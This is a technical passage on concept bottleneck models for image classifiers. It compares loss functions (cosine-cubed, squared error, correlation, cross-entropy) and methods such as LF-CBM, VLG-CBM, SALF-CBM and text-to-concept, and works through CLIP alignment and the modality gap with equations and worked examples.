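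The notebook also shows that many of plain cosine's errors were near misses. With ImageNet validation images, plain cosine ranked the correct name first for 15.9% of neurons and in the top five for 43.8%, and the correct name's median rank was 7 out of 1,000. Plain cosine may be detecting the right relationship but favouring certain concepts for the wrong reason, though only a run with centred scores could confirm this.

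Later results suggest that Pearson correlation is a serious alternative to cosine-cubed. In the 2025 study of evaluation measures, Oikarinen and colleagues used each measure to score correct and incorrect names for neurons with known concepts in ten set-ups. A measure would get a result of 1 if it scored every correct pair of neuron and name higher than every incorrect pair. Pearson correlation had the highest average, 0.877, followed by plain cosine at 0.867, but the study did not test cosine-cubed.

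The same study gives a reason to be wary of emphasising the top images. When the researchers computed the correlation from 25 highly activating inputs and 25 random ones, the average fell to 0.661, and the measure often failed to penalise names that were too general. Cosine-cubed doesn't necessarily share this weakness, since it still uses every image. For an ideal neuron that responds to exactly 1% of the images, a name that fits those images and an equal number of others scores 0.70 instead of 1 with Pearson correlation and 0.71 with cosine-cubed, so both penalise it about equally. The cube changes almost nothing for clean yes-or-no concepts, but with graded scores it favours neurons like A over neurons like B.

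### Models and running time

Oikarinen and colleagues built LF-CBMs for five datasets.

| Dataset | Training images | Backbone | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder | 128 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder | 824 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 5,900 | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 211 |
| Places365 | 1–2 million | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 2,202 |
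| ImageNet | About 1.28 million | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 4,505 |

The number of concepts grows roughly with the number of classes, because GPT-3 suggests new phrases for each class. CUB has relatively few concepts because its list came only from the question about important features.

The two CIFAR models use a backbone trained to match images with text, so their features should be unusually easy to map to CLIP concept scores. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether the method works for a network trained without text. The other three models have backbones of that kind. The Places365 model is perhaps the hardest test of the three, since its backbone was trained to classify ImageNet's categories and the concepts describe scenes.

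A full run took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one Nvidia Tesla P100 graphics card. Running the images through the backbone and CLIP took most of that time. The saved outputs can be reused, and training the model on them took less than four hours for each dataset. The ImageNet classifier was about 72% accurate, compared with 76% for the original ResNet-50.

### The 0.45 filter

Oikarinen and colleagues ran a newly generated CIFAR-10 list of 177 concepts through all the filters. The length limit removed 3, the filter for similarity to class names removed 10, and the filter for similarity to other concepts removed another 10.

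The next filter removed 7 concepts whose five highest CLIP scores averaged less than 0.25. It is meant to remove concepts that don't occur in the training images, but the seven included "legs" and "long legs", even though CIFAR-10 has many images of horses, deer and dogs. A fixed minimum can remove a common concept because its phrase tends to score low. The minimum also had to vary by dataset, and was 0.26 for CUB and 0.28 for Places365 and ImageNet.

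The first four filters left 147 concepts, for which the projection layer was trained. Five neurons then had a validation similarity below 0.45:

- "a bed"
- "a coffee mug"
- "a crew"
- "a house"
- "a wheel"

The first four are unsurprising because CIFAR-10 consists of pictures of animals and vehicles, in which a bed or a coffee mug would appear only by chance. CLIP's scores for "a bed" still vary between pictures, but that variation may have little to do with beds, and the features may not predict it. "A wheel" is more surprising because the dataset contains thousands of cars and trucks, and the model kept "four wheels", which received one of the largest weights for the class "automobile". A concept can therefore fail the filter even when it is visible in many images and the model has a working neuron for something very similar.

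The filter removes few concepts. In an experiment with another ImageNet list, the model had 4,380 concepts with the filter and 4,462 without it, a difference of 1.8%. Task accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

Oikarinen and colleagues chose 0.45 by hand as a good sign that a neuron was interpretable, and describe their cut-offs in general as mostly the product of trial and error. A rough conversion to correlation helps to show how strict it is. If a neuron's outputs and CLIP's scores jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation r, then

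cosine-cubed similarity = (3r + 2r³) / 5

A similarity of 0.45 corresponds to r ≈ 0.60, so a neuron with that similarity explains about 36% of the variance in CLIP's scores. This conversion can be far off when the scores are distributed differently. For example, Neuron A has a correlation of 0.62 but easily passes with a similarity of 0.97. A concept with a few extreme images could produce a similar result.

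A high similarity can also depend on very few images. If we remove image 1 from the worked example and re-centre the remaining scores, neuron A's similarity drops from 0.97 to −0.24. A real validation set is much larger, but a concept found in only one ImageNet class can appear in only about 50 validation images, and the similarity for that concept may depend mainly on them.

The filter catches neurons that fit the training images but don't track CLIP's scores on new ones. This is especially useful for CUB, where all the weights are learned from fewer than 6,000 images. The filter works best when its images are used for nothing else. In LF-CBM, the validation images also determine when training stops, which makes the similarities slightly too high. For *CEIR*, a method that uses the same projection layer to group images without class labels, Cui, Li and colleagues (2023) periodically checked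 the test set to decide when to stop, so a similarity measured on those test images would have the same bias.

A neuron can pass the filter while matching a related concept better than its own, because the filter checks only its similarity to its own concept. For example, a neuron trained for "a red head" could pass with a similarity of 0.5 to that phrase even if its similarity to "a woodpecker" were 0.7. Running CLIP-Dissect on the trained neuron with the full list of concepts would reveal this problem, but it could not distinguish two concepts with nearly identical columns.

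An average over many images does not guarantee the score for any one of them. In the finished ImageNet model, the neuron for "a hat" still responded strongly to a strainer. Oikarinen and colleagues list incorrect concept activations as one of four kinds of error they found in that model. People who looked at each neuron's most activating images generally agreed with the concept names, but the cubed objective gives extra weight to those images.

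Finally, the filter compares the neuron only with CLIP. If CLIP gives the same average score to bird photographs whether or not the named part is visible, a neuron that copies those scores perfectly still has a similarity of 1. Raising the cut-off from 0.45 to 0.9 would select neurons that copy CLIP more closely, including its mistakes.

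## Other objectives and other sources of concept targets

Methods developed after LF-CBM change the projection layer's targets, its loss function, or both. The targets may be CLIP's scores for parts of an image rather than the whole image, yes/no labels from an object detector, or the outputs of an earlier model. The loss function determines which properties of the targets carry over to the learned scores.

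### What each loss preserves

The main alternatives to cosine-cubed similarity are squared error, Pearson correlation and binary cross-entropy. Squared error is the average of (q − p)² over the images, where q is the neuron's output and p is the target. Binary cross-entropy needs a label o for each image, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent:

loss = −o log σ(q) − (1 − o) log(1 − σ(q))

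The function σ(q) = 1/(1 + e^−q) turns the output into a probability.

The five images with CLIP scores (2, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −1) show how the measures differ. Neuron A matched the top image but put the other four in the wrong order, while neuron B ranked those four correctly but missed the top one. The table also includes an exact copy of CLIP's scores and a copy with 2 added to every score. For cross-entropy, only image 1 is labeled "present".

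| Measure | Exact copy | Copy plus 2 | Neuron A | Neuron B | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (0 is best) | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Level, spread and ranking |
| Correlation (1 is best) | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.46 | Ranking and relative distances |
| Cosine-cubed (1 is best) | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.08 | Extreme scores |
| Cross-entropy (0 is best) | 0.44 | 1.39 | 0.44 | 0.80 | A threshold for "present" |

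The shifted copy has the highest squared error, although it ranks the images in the same order as CLIP. Even a neuron that always outputs 0 would have a lower error, at 1.3.

For a linear projection layer, though, squared error and correlation are nearly the same objective. If the layer has a constant term and no penalty on large weights, the weights that minimise squared error also maximise correlation. Only the scale and offset of the outputs differ, and LF-CBM would remove both by standardising the outputs before the final classifier. The choice matters when someone reads the raw scores, but squared error does not fully preserve those either. If the correlation with CLIP is 0.6 and the scores are normally distributed, images with CLIP scores three standard deviations above average get predictions only about 1.1 standard deviations above average (0.6² × 3).

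*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP while fitting the concept layer. When the backbone is trained this way, squared error can also give concepts with widely varying targets more influence on the features that all concepts share. This cannot happen with a frozen backbone, because training changes only each concept's own weights.

Cross-entropy gives neuron A the same loss as the perfect copy because both assign the same four values to the images without the concept, though in a different order, and the labels treat those images as equally negative. However, unlike the other measures, cross-entropy lets an output of 0 be interpreted as a 50% probability that the concept is present.

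### Yes/no labels from an object detector

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaced CLIP's scores with labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around the parts of an image that match a phrase and gives each box a confidence value. Training has four steps.

1. A language model lists concepts for each class, as in LF-CBM.
2. For each training image, the detector looks for the concepts on the list for that image's class. Only boxes with a confidence above 0.15 count.
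3. A concept gets the label 1 if it has a box in the image and 0 otherwise. Concepts that have no box in any image leave the list.
4. The projection layer learns to predict the labels with binary cross-entropy. Some of the training images are crops of a single box, labelled only with that box's concept.

The third step should remove concepts that a photograph can't show, such as "loud music", which appeared in LF-CBM. Cross-entropy also provides the missing threshold, but VLG-CBM partly discards it by standardising the outputs before the final classifier. For example, if a rare concept has an average output of −4, an image with an output of −2 gets a positive standardised score, even though its predicted probability of showing the concept is only 12%.

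The explanations rely less on absent concepts. In the bird model, negated concepts such as "NOT yellow feet" made up 0.56% of the five largest contributions to each prediction, compared with 23.10% in LF-CBM. This is probably partly because the yes/no labels are rarely "yes", which pushes the outputs for most images towards similar low values that contribute little.

To check the labels, Srivastava and colleagues ran the detector with the human-labelled bird attributes that Koh and colleagues had used. It found 97% of the attributes that were present, but about 28% of its detections were wrong. Raising the confidence cut-off to 0.20 reduced the share of present attributes it found to 87% without making the detections more accurate.

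Searching only for the concepts on the class's own list creates another problem, which that check could not reveal. If the list for a red-headed species omits "a red head", every photograph of that species gets the label 0 for a concept that is plainly visible. The projection layer can reduce its loss by recognising the species, so its "red head" score may depend partly on the species as well as the head colour.

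When each class could use about five concepts on average, VLG-CBM classified images more accurately than LF-CBM on the same backbones, with 75.79% against 53.51% on CUB and 73.15% against 60.30% on ImageNet. This comparison changes the target, the loss and the concept filter together, so it cannot show which change helped. Accuracy is also weak evidence about concepts, since a projection layer of random numbers reached 68.91% on CUB. Accuracy barely changed when 20% of the training images were crops (75.83%, against 75.73% without crops), but it fell to 72.29% when all were.

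VLG-CBM still depends on an outside model. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that earlier methods depended on CLIP in the same way.

### Matching scores region by region

VLG-CBM uses bounding boxes to help create its labels, but its projection layer still receives a single feature vector averaged over a grid of positions, which loses location information. Spatial methods retain this information by keeping the grid.

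In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) obtain a CLIP score for each region of an image by drawing a red circle around it, which shifts CLIP's response towards that region while leaving the rest of the picture visible. Their method, SALF-CBM, places the circle at each point of a 7 × 7 grid and scores all 49 versions of the image against every concept. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images therefore require about 63 million image encodings. The projection layer uses the same weights for a concept at every grid point, so it has no more weights than LF-CBM's layer. The loss is the cosine-cubed similarity summed over all concepts and grid points.

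This loss compares different images at the same grid point. Users reading a heatmap compare points within one image, which the loss never does directly. Only the shared weights connect those points. Scores for different concepts are also on unrelated scales, as in LF-CBM. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, object that SALF-CBM therefore cannot determine which concept is most likely to be present in a given region.

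Benou and Riklin Raviv tested SALF-CBM's heatmaps on 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines of the main object. They trained a version whose concepts were phrases of the form "An image of a {class}" and used its heatmaps to separate the object from the background. It classified 76.94% of pixels correctly, compared with 73.04% for FullGrad, the best of six standard heatmap methods on that measure. FullGrad had higher average precision, at 88.35% against 85.31%. The test shows that SALF-CBM can locate whole objects from classes its backbone was trained on, but not that a "red head" neuron responds to a woodpecker's head and not the rest of its body.

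Jeon and colleagues tested parts directly. Their own model, LCBM, cuts the image into patches and uses CLIP to select the few concepts that best fit each patch. Each concept also has a prototype, a learned vector that should resemble the backbone's features wherever the concept appears. For each concept, an added loss reduces the difference between a map of how much each region influences the concept's score and a map of how closely each region resembles the prototype. This shifts the source of the score to the regions where the concept appears.

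No loss term trains the concept score itself to match CLIP's score. The rest of the training signal comes from class labels, and training also adjusts the backbone. LCBM is therefore a new classifier, and its concept scores do not describe the network it started from.

For the first test, people marked the locations of parts such as wings and beaks in a sample of images. Jeon and colleagues used GradCAM, a standard heatmap method, to find the area that most affected each concept score. The table shows how often that area contained the marked point.

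| Dataset | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 65.3% | 53.8% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet animals | 56.9% | 54.8% | 82.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 38.3% | 20.9% | 71.6% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions) | 86.6% | 64.8% | 84.6% |

A large area is more likely to contain the point by chance, which may favour LCBM. When the measure was overlap with a box around the part, LCBM's lead over LF-CBM shrank on CUB (29.7% against 28.3%) and ImageNet animals (28.6% against 26.3%), but remained large on cars (30.4% against 18.2%).

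VLG-CBM came last on all four datasets, although it was the only one of the three to learn from boxes. It did better at identifying whether a concept was present. GPT-4o confirmed 68% of the concepts that contributed most to its CUB predictions, compared with 45% for LF-CBM. Labels from boxes can evidently improve the choice of concepts without making their scores depend on the right region.

The second test blacked out the part and measured how much of the concept score remained. On CUB, 79% remained for LCBM, 87% for LF-CBM and 90% for VLG-CBM. These percentages understate the effect because Jeon and colleagues first passed the scores through a sigmoid, so a raw score that falls from 1 to 0 still leaves 68%. The result also depends on each model's output scale, which LF-CBM's loss does not fix. A black rectangle can change a score just because it is unusual, so a fair comparison would also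 black out an area of the same size elsewhere.

### Matching and reconstruction for CLIP itself

CLIP's own image vectors can also go through a learned concept projection. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, do this to break CLIP's choice of class into contributions from concepts. CLIP scores class k by the dot product v · t_k of the image vector v and the text vector t_k for the class name. Their method, EZPC, multiplies both vectors by a matrix A with one column per concept, then takes the dot product of the results:

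class score = (vA) · (t_k A) = v A Aᵀ t_kᵀ

Each concept adds one term to this score, so its contribution is easy to read.

The obvious choice for A, Φ, fails badly, as the first row of the next table shows. The columns of Φ are CLIP's text vectors for the concepts, so with this choice the entries of vA are ordinary CLIP concept scores. The test used 100 ImageNet classes, 80 of which appeared in training, and the model had to choose among all 100.

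| Training of A | Accuracy on the 80 seen classes | Accuracy on the 20 unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (A = Φ) | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Matching loss only | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Reconstruction loss only | 68.0% | 70.8% |
| Both losses | 67.4% | 69.0% |
| Original CLIP | 68.0% | 70.7% |

An accuracy of 1.3% on 80 classes and 0% on the rest matches what a model would get by choosing the same class for every image. This probably happens because CLIP's concept vectors are similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69 between different concepts, so a class name that scores fairly high on most concepts is chosen whatever the image shows.

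EZPC starts from A = Φ and minimises a matching loss plus λ times a reconstruction loss. The matching loss is the average squared difference between A and Φ, which is zero at the start, so minimising it alone would leave A unchanged. The reconstruction loss measures how far the class probabilities computed from concept scores are from CLIP's own probabilities. It prevents the concept scores from losing the information that CLIP uses to tell classes apart.

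Reconstruction alone gives the best accuracy but does not keep each column of A tied to its concept, because A appears in the formula only in the product A Aᵀ. Replacing A with AR, where R is a rotation matrix, leaves that product unchanged, since A R Rᵀ Aᵀ = A Aᵀ. Every class score stays the same, but the concept scores become mixtures of one another. The matching loss ties the column for "a red head" to that phrase. With λ = 1, the concepts in the published example fit the image, whereas with λ = 100, unrelated concepts appeared among the strongest.

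Even with both losses, training moves the columns far from their original text vectors. The average cosine between a learned column and its original vector is 0.65, which is lower than the average of 0.69 between two different concepts in the original matrix. Ozdemir and colleagues take the 0.65 as evidence that the concept keeps its meaning, but a more convincing check would be whether each learned column is closer to its own phrase than to the other phrases.

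### Training for stable scores

Small changes to the concept list or the image can alter concept scores even when the image's content stays the same. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured this for LF-CBM as ‖c₁ − c₂‖/‖c₁‖, where c₁ and c₂ are the concept scores before and after a change. Replacing 10% of the words in the CUB concept list with synonyms gave 0.232, and adding very faint noise to the images gave 0.171.

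They then adjust LF-CBM's projection layer with a loss that has four terms:

- the class probabilities should stay close to those of the original LF-CBM
- the highest-scoring concepts should stay the same as in the original
- the class probabilities should change little under the worst small disturbance of the concept scores
- the highest-scoring concepts should also change little under such a disturbance.

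Which concepts rank highest changes in jumps, so training uses a smooth substitute for the second and fourth terms.

On CUB, the change after synonym replacement fell from 0.232 to 0.012, and the change after image noise fell from 0.171 to 0.010. Classification accuracy stayed almost the same. With the first term alone, the change after synonym replacement stayed at 0.232, and adding only the fourth term reduced it to 0.057.

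None of the four terms refers to CLIP or to what the picture shows. The first two tie the new layer to LF-CBM, including its errors. The last two reward scores that stay stable under a small disturbance, whether or not those scores are correct. The starting figures are also hard to interpret, because it is surprising that noise too faint to see would change the scores by 17%. If Lai and colleagues retrained LF-CBM for each test, some of the change may come from different random starting weights, and retraining it with no disturbance would show how much.

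*Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for medical images, keeps the same projection loss. It adds random noise to the input and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to restore noisy data, before computing the concepts. The final classifier also receives the backbone's features directly, so the prediction no longer depends only on the concept scores.

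### Comparisons that change only the objective

No ablation from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare squared error, correlation, cosine-cubed similarity and cross-entropy on the same frozen backbone. The EZPC table varies only the objective, but it does so for CLIP's own vectors. SALF-CBM comes close to varying only the concept targets, since it uses the same loss and backbones as LF-CBM. It reached 75.32% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.95% for LF-CBM, and 74.35% on CUB, compared with 74.31%. However, it also kept more concepts (4,741 against 4,505 on ImageNet).

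*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) trains concept scores either with cross-entropy on concept labels alone or with an added loss for the bird species. It then freezes the scores and fits the same simple linear classifier to each set, so the classifier's accuracy measures how much class information the scores contain. The same design would supply the missing comparison if the concept loss were replaced with cosine-cubed similarity or squared error.

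*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) varies the balance between a task loss and a concept loss. Training with both losses worked better than training with the task loss alone, and the model could still classify images to some extent when trained only on concepts. Image scores trained on yes/no labels were more spread out than text scores trained on similarities. That fits the idea that yes/no targets separate "present" from "absent" more clearly, but the two sets of scores differ in input type as well as in target.

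*CE-FAM* (2025) trains a map from a network's activations to the image vector of a vision-language model such as CLIP, with an additional loss on the similarity to a list of concepts. In an ablation on a ResNet-50, the additional loss made the image regions found for each concept more accurate. Without it, training needed no concept list, and the method still located concepts better than the earlier methods in the comparison.

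## Aligning a whole feature space to CLIP with one affine map

A projection layer can score only the concepts it was trained on, and each new concept requires training another row of weights. Moayeri and colleagues avoid this with text-to-concept, which fits a single map from the backbone's features to CLIP's whole image vector. Any phrase that CLIP's text encoder can process can then be used as a concept without further training.

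### Fitting the aligner

The map is affine: it multiplies the feature vector f(x) by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b. Training chooses W and b to minimise the average squared error

(1/N) Σ_x ‖W f(x) + b − v(x)‖²

where v(x) is CLIP's vector for image x. The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared entries, so this amounts to one ordinary linear regression for each entry of v(x). There are 512 entries in the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP that Moayeri and colleagues use. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, W and b together hold about 1.05 million numbers, compared with 9.2 million in LF-CBM's projection layer for ImageNet.

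Moayeri and colleagues fit the aligner to the ImageNet training images by gradient descent for six epochs (passes through the data). They first rescale the backbone's features to a variance of 4.5, because some networks' features vary so little that numerical precision becomes a problem.

To encode a concept, they put the phrase into several templates, such as "a bad photo of the {}" and "art of the {}", and average the resulting text vectors. For a setting like "in a tree", they also average over the names of all ImageNet classes, so that the vector doesn't depend on any particular object. Using the word "object" instead of the class names gave similar results. The concept score is the cosine similarity between the averaged text vector and the aligned features W f(x) + b.

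Moayeri and colleagues chose an affine map because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the features. A deep network could learn to recognise things by itself, whereas an affine map can only reweight and add up what the backbone already computes. They also tried mapping CLIP's text vectors into the backbone's feature space, but this worked less well, possibly because CLIP's vectors have fewer dimensions than the features of most of the backbones.

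The same least-squares fit is still in use. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) builds on it to look for small sets of concepts that account for a prediction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* compares aligned features with phrases that a language model and a vision-language model suggest for the image.

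### How closely the aligned features match

Moayeri and colleagues fitted aligners between many pairs of networks and measured the results in two ways. The coefficient of determination, R², compares the aligner with a trivial map that always predicts the average vector:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the aligner) / (squared error of the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for an aligner that does no better than always predicting the average features. Retained accuracy measures how well the aligned features work with the target network's classifier. If the target network classifies 70% of images correctly from its own features and 63% from aligned ones, the retained accuracy is 63/70, or 90%.

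R² on ImageNet's test images was above 0.6 for many pairs of networks, and highest between networks of the same kind. Retained accuracy was high when aligners mapped other networks to CLIP, but lower when they mapped CLIP to other networks.

An R² of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. If a concept's predicted scores reached that correlation with CLIP's scores and followed a bell-shaped distribution, the cosine-cubed similarity between the two would be about 0.65, well above LF-CBM's cut-off of 0.45. But R² for the whole vector is an average over many directions, and a concept's score depends on only one of them, so the aligner can predict most of the variation between ImageNet photographs and still predict the scores for a particular phrase poorly.

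Retained accuracy has a different weakness in that it can exceed 100%. Aligned features from supervised vision transformers sometimes gave higher accuracy with another network's classifier than that network's own features did. Those aligned features must differ from the target's, since an exact copy would score 100%. High retained accuracy therefore shows that the classes remain easy to separate after alignment, but not that the aligner has reproduced the target vector.

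A random fifth of ImageNet's training images, about 256,000, was enough to train the aligner to full accuracy. Images from about a third of the classes were also enough, which suggests that an aligner can work on categories it wasn't trained on. Both tests aligned features to SimCLR, a network trained on ImageNet without labels. CLIP learned from very different images, so aligning to it may take more data.

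### What the aligned features can recognise

Moayeri and colleagues next used the aligned features for zero-shot classification, which predicts the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. Their backbones had about 25 million parameters and were trained only on ImageNet, which is about 0.3% the size of CLIP's training set. The CLIP model used for comparison had about 80 million parameters.

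Vision transformers trained without labels reached about 85% accuracy when sorting ImageNet images into 17 broad categories, where guessing would give 6%. Some of the grouping may come from CLIP, because the aligner was trained on CLIP's vectors for ImageNet images.

Digit recognition was barely better than chance for most backbones. An adversarially trained ResNet (one trained on images altered to mislead it) did about twice as well as the others on handwritten digits, but still far worse than CLIP, whose own accuracy was low. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the backbones have not learned what distinguishes one digit from another, since this helps little in classifying ImageNet photographs. The failure is partly reassuring because it shows that an affine map to CLIP does not automatically give a backbone all of CLIP's abilities.

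Most backbones named colours better than CLIP did. However, the test had only 11 images, so each correct answer raised accuracy by 9 percentage points. Each image was a patch of uniform colour, very unlike the photographs used to fit the aligner. In the next experiment, which used real photographs, colours were the least reliable concepts.

That experiment used RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet images in ten classes with labels for 28 attributes. Moayeri and colleagues aligned a ResNet-50 to CLIP, computed a score for each attribute, and trained a linear classifier on the scores. The resulting concept bottleneck model was 93.8% accurate, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier given the true attribute labels.

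Moayeri and colleagues checked the attribute scores using AUROC, the same measure as CoSy's AUC, which here shows how well a score separates images with the attribute from images without it. The average was 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. Attributes that name parts of objects did best, some almost perfectly. In one published error, the model classified a truck as a ship, and the attribute that most favoured "ship" was "blue". The researchers suspect that the model associates ships with blue water and sky.

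### Training the aligner on class names instead

The aligner can also learn directly from labelled images. The text vectors of the 1,000 ImageNet class names act as a fixed classifier, and training adjusts W and b with a cross-entropy loss until the aligned features have a high cosine similarity with the correct name's vector. Moayeri and colleagues compared this method with least squares on two ResNet-50s and two vision transformers. The table gives the zero-shot accuracy of least squares minus that of cross-entropy, in percentage points.

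| Test data | ResNets | Vision transformers | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to ImageNet | −1.5 | −8.5 | −5.0 |
| Not related (such as textures, hair colour and house numbers) | +14.7 | +7.7 | +11.2 |

Cross-entropy doesn't reward the aligner for keeping information that doesn't help distinguish the 1,000 classes. If "striped" and "dotted" versions of the same object have the same label, the aligner can map them to the same vector without increasing the loss. Least squares penalises this whenever CLIP's vectors for the two images differ. Least squares is therefore safer for concept scores, since most concepts are not class names.

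The vision transformers gained much more from cross-entropy on ImageNet-like data. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to the transformers' features having fewer dimensions than CLIP's 512-dimensional vector. An affine map cannot add dimensions, so the predicted vectors can't vary in all 512 directions, and a least-squares fit leaves errors in some of them. Minimizing cross-entropy only requires enough directions to separate the classes.

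### How the two routes are related

With ordinary least squares and the same images, fitting a row of weights for each concept gives exactly the same scores as fitting one map to the whole CLIP vector.

Let F be a table with one row per training image, containing the backbone's features and a 1 for the constant term. Let V contain CLIP's image vectors, scaled to length 1, and let T contain the text vectors, with one row per concept. The concept matrix is then P = V Tᵀ. Provided that no feature is an exact weighted sum of the others, the least-squares weights for predicting any table Y from F are

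(FᵀF)⁻¹ Fᵀ Y

To regress directly on the concept scores, we set Y = P:

(FᵀF)⁻¹ Fᵀ P = (FᵀF)⁻¹ Fᵀ (V Tᵀ) = [(FᵀF)⁻¹ Fᵀ V] Tᵀ

The part in square brackets is the aligner, fitted to CLIP's image vectors. Multiplying its output by the text vectors gives the same scores as fitting a separate regression for each concept.

A small example has three images, one backbone feature and CLIP vectors with two entries. The concept's text vector is (0.8, 0.6).

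| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone feature | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| CLIP's image vector | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| CLIP concept score | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Image vector predicted by the aligner | (0.60, 0.87) | (0.80, 0.47) | (1.00, 0.07) |
| Predicted vector · text vector | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Score from direct regression | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Cosine of predicted vector and text vector | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

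The two regressions give the same score for every image. A least-squares fit with a constant term also maximises correlation, so on the training images no linear map of these features can correlate more closely with CLIP's scores than the aligner's dot products do. This holds for any phrase, including one chosen after the aligner is fitted. The aligner would also be a useful baseline for LF-CBM because it takes little compute, and comparing LF-CBM's projection layer with an aligner fitted to the same images would show what the cube adds.

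The last row of the table shows one reason the published methods differ. Text-to-concept uses cosines, so it divides each dot product by the length of the predicted vector, which least squares does not keep at 1. All the concepts for one image share the same divisor, so their order stays the same and zero-shot classification isn't affected. But the order of the images for one concept can change. In the example, image 1 has the highest dot product but image 2 has the highest cosine. The cosine agrees with CLIP here, but it may not in general.

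LF-CBM breaks the equivalence by cubing the scores. Cubing gives different images the most weight for different concepts, so one shared regression no longer works for every concept. The equivalence also fails if the aligner predicts CLIP image vectors that have not been scaled to length 1.

A penalty on the squared size of the weights changes the formula, but the solution still depends linearly on Y, so the two routes agree if they use the same penalty. They no longer agree if each concept has its own penalty, if training stops at a different time for each concept, or if the penalty pushes individual weights to exactly zero.

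Finally, LF-CBM deletes concepts that its neurons predict poorly, while text-to-concept returns a score for any phrase, even one that has little to do with the features. A similar filter would be easy to add by comparing the aligned scores with CLIP's on held-out images.

### At most 512 independent concepts

The factorization P = V Tᵀ also limits what a long concept list can add. V has 512 columns, so the rank of P, the number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed 512. With CLIP vectors of this size, at least 3,993 of the columns for LF-CBM's 4,505 ImageNet concepts would be exact weighted sums of the rest. Aligned scores have the same limit, whether dot products or cosines.

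This makes the weights of a classifier trained on such scores ambiguous. Suppose the text vector for "a red hat" were exactly halfway between those for "a red thing" and "a hat". Replacing a weight of 1 on "a red hat" with weights of 0.5 on each of the other two would then change the concepts in the explanation without changing any prediction. With thousands of phrases, many such exchanges are possible, usually involving more than three concepts. A penalty that favours few concepts selects one set of weights, but this doesn't show that the others are wrong.

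If 512 concepts have linearly independent text vectors, their dot products with the aligned image vector determine all 512 of its entries. The layer then no longer restricts the information that reaches the classifier, and adding more phrases only gives more ways to describe that information.

The cube relaxes the limit for LF-CBM because cubing every entry of a matrix generally raises its rank. The weights of the projection layer no longer have to be combinations of 512 rows, so with a ResNet-50 the layer's outputs can have a rank of up to 2,048. They can therefore carry more information from the backbone than CLIP's own scores could.

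### The gap between image and text vectors

The aligner learns from CLIP's image vectors, but the concepts come from text vectors, so the modality gap affects aligned scores too. *Mind the Gap* measured the gap on 5,000 captioned photographs. The average cosine between two images was 0.47, and between two captions 0.51, so each kind of vector forms a narrow cone. The centres of the two cones were 0.82 apart. These figures imply that an image and a randomly chosen caption have an average cosine of (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²)/2 ≈ 0.15, so even an unrelated phrase usually scores well above zero.

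The cones are present before training. In a ResNet with random weights, the features of two images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and 25 random initialisations produced 25 distinct cones. *Mind the Gap* concludes that the embeddings from CLIP's two encoders start out apart and that the contrastive loss keeps them apart. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) cites contrary evidence. In those experiments, neither the initialisation nor differences in the data explained the gap, and adding terms to the loss reduced it.

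Because the least-squares fit includes a constant term, the aligned vectors have exactly the same average over the training images, v̄, as CLIP's image vectors. The aligned features are therefore as far from the text vectors as CLIP's own image vectors are. For a concept with text vector t, the aligned dot products include a fixed offset of v̄ · t, the concept's average CLIP score.

Alignment makes the offset more important because it shrinks the spread of a concept's scores but not the offset. If the aligner predicts a concept's scores with an R² of 0.6, the standard deviation of the predicted scores is √0.6, or 77%, of the standard deviation of CLIP's scores. With an R² of 0.1, it is 32%. When concepts are ranked by their scores for the same image, those with high offsets can therefore rank first more often than they would with CLIP's own image vectors.

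In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) describe the gap as roughly a constant vector, at right angles to the directions in which images and texts vary. They also describe both sets of vectors as averaging zero in every direction other than the gap. If these conditions held, v̄ · t would be the same for every phrase, so the offsets would do no harm. They show that a linear classifier trained on image vectors with a regularised squared loss would then work equally well on text vectors.

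Their measurements support the claim of a right angle, with an average cosine of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The claim about the averages is weaker, because many small entries can add up to a long vector. Outside the gap direction, the entries of the average vector have a mean of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.02, which over 512 entries gives a length of 0.45 (0.02 × √512). Images and texts can therefore share a substantial average direction, and phrases closer to it get higher offsets.

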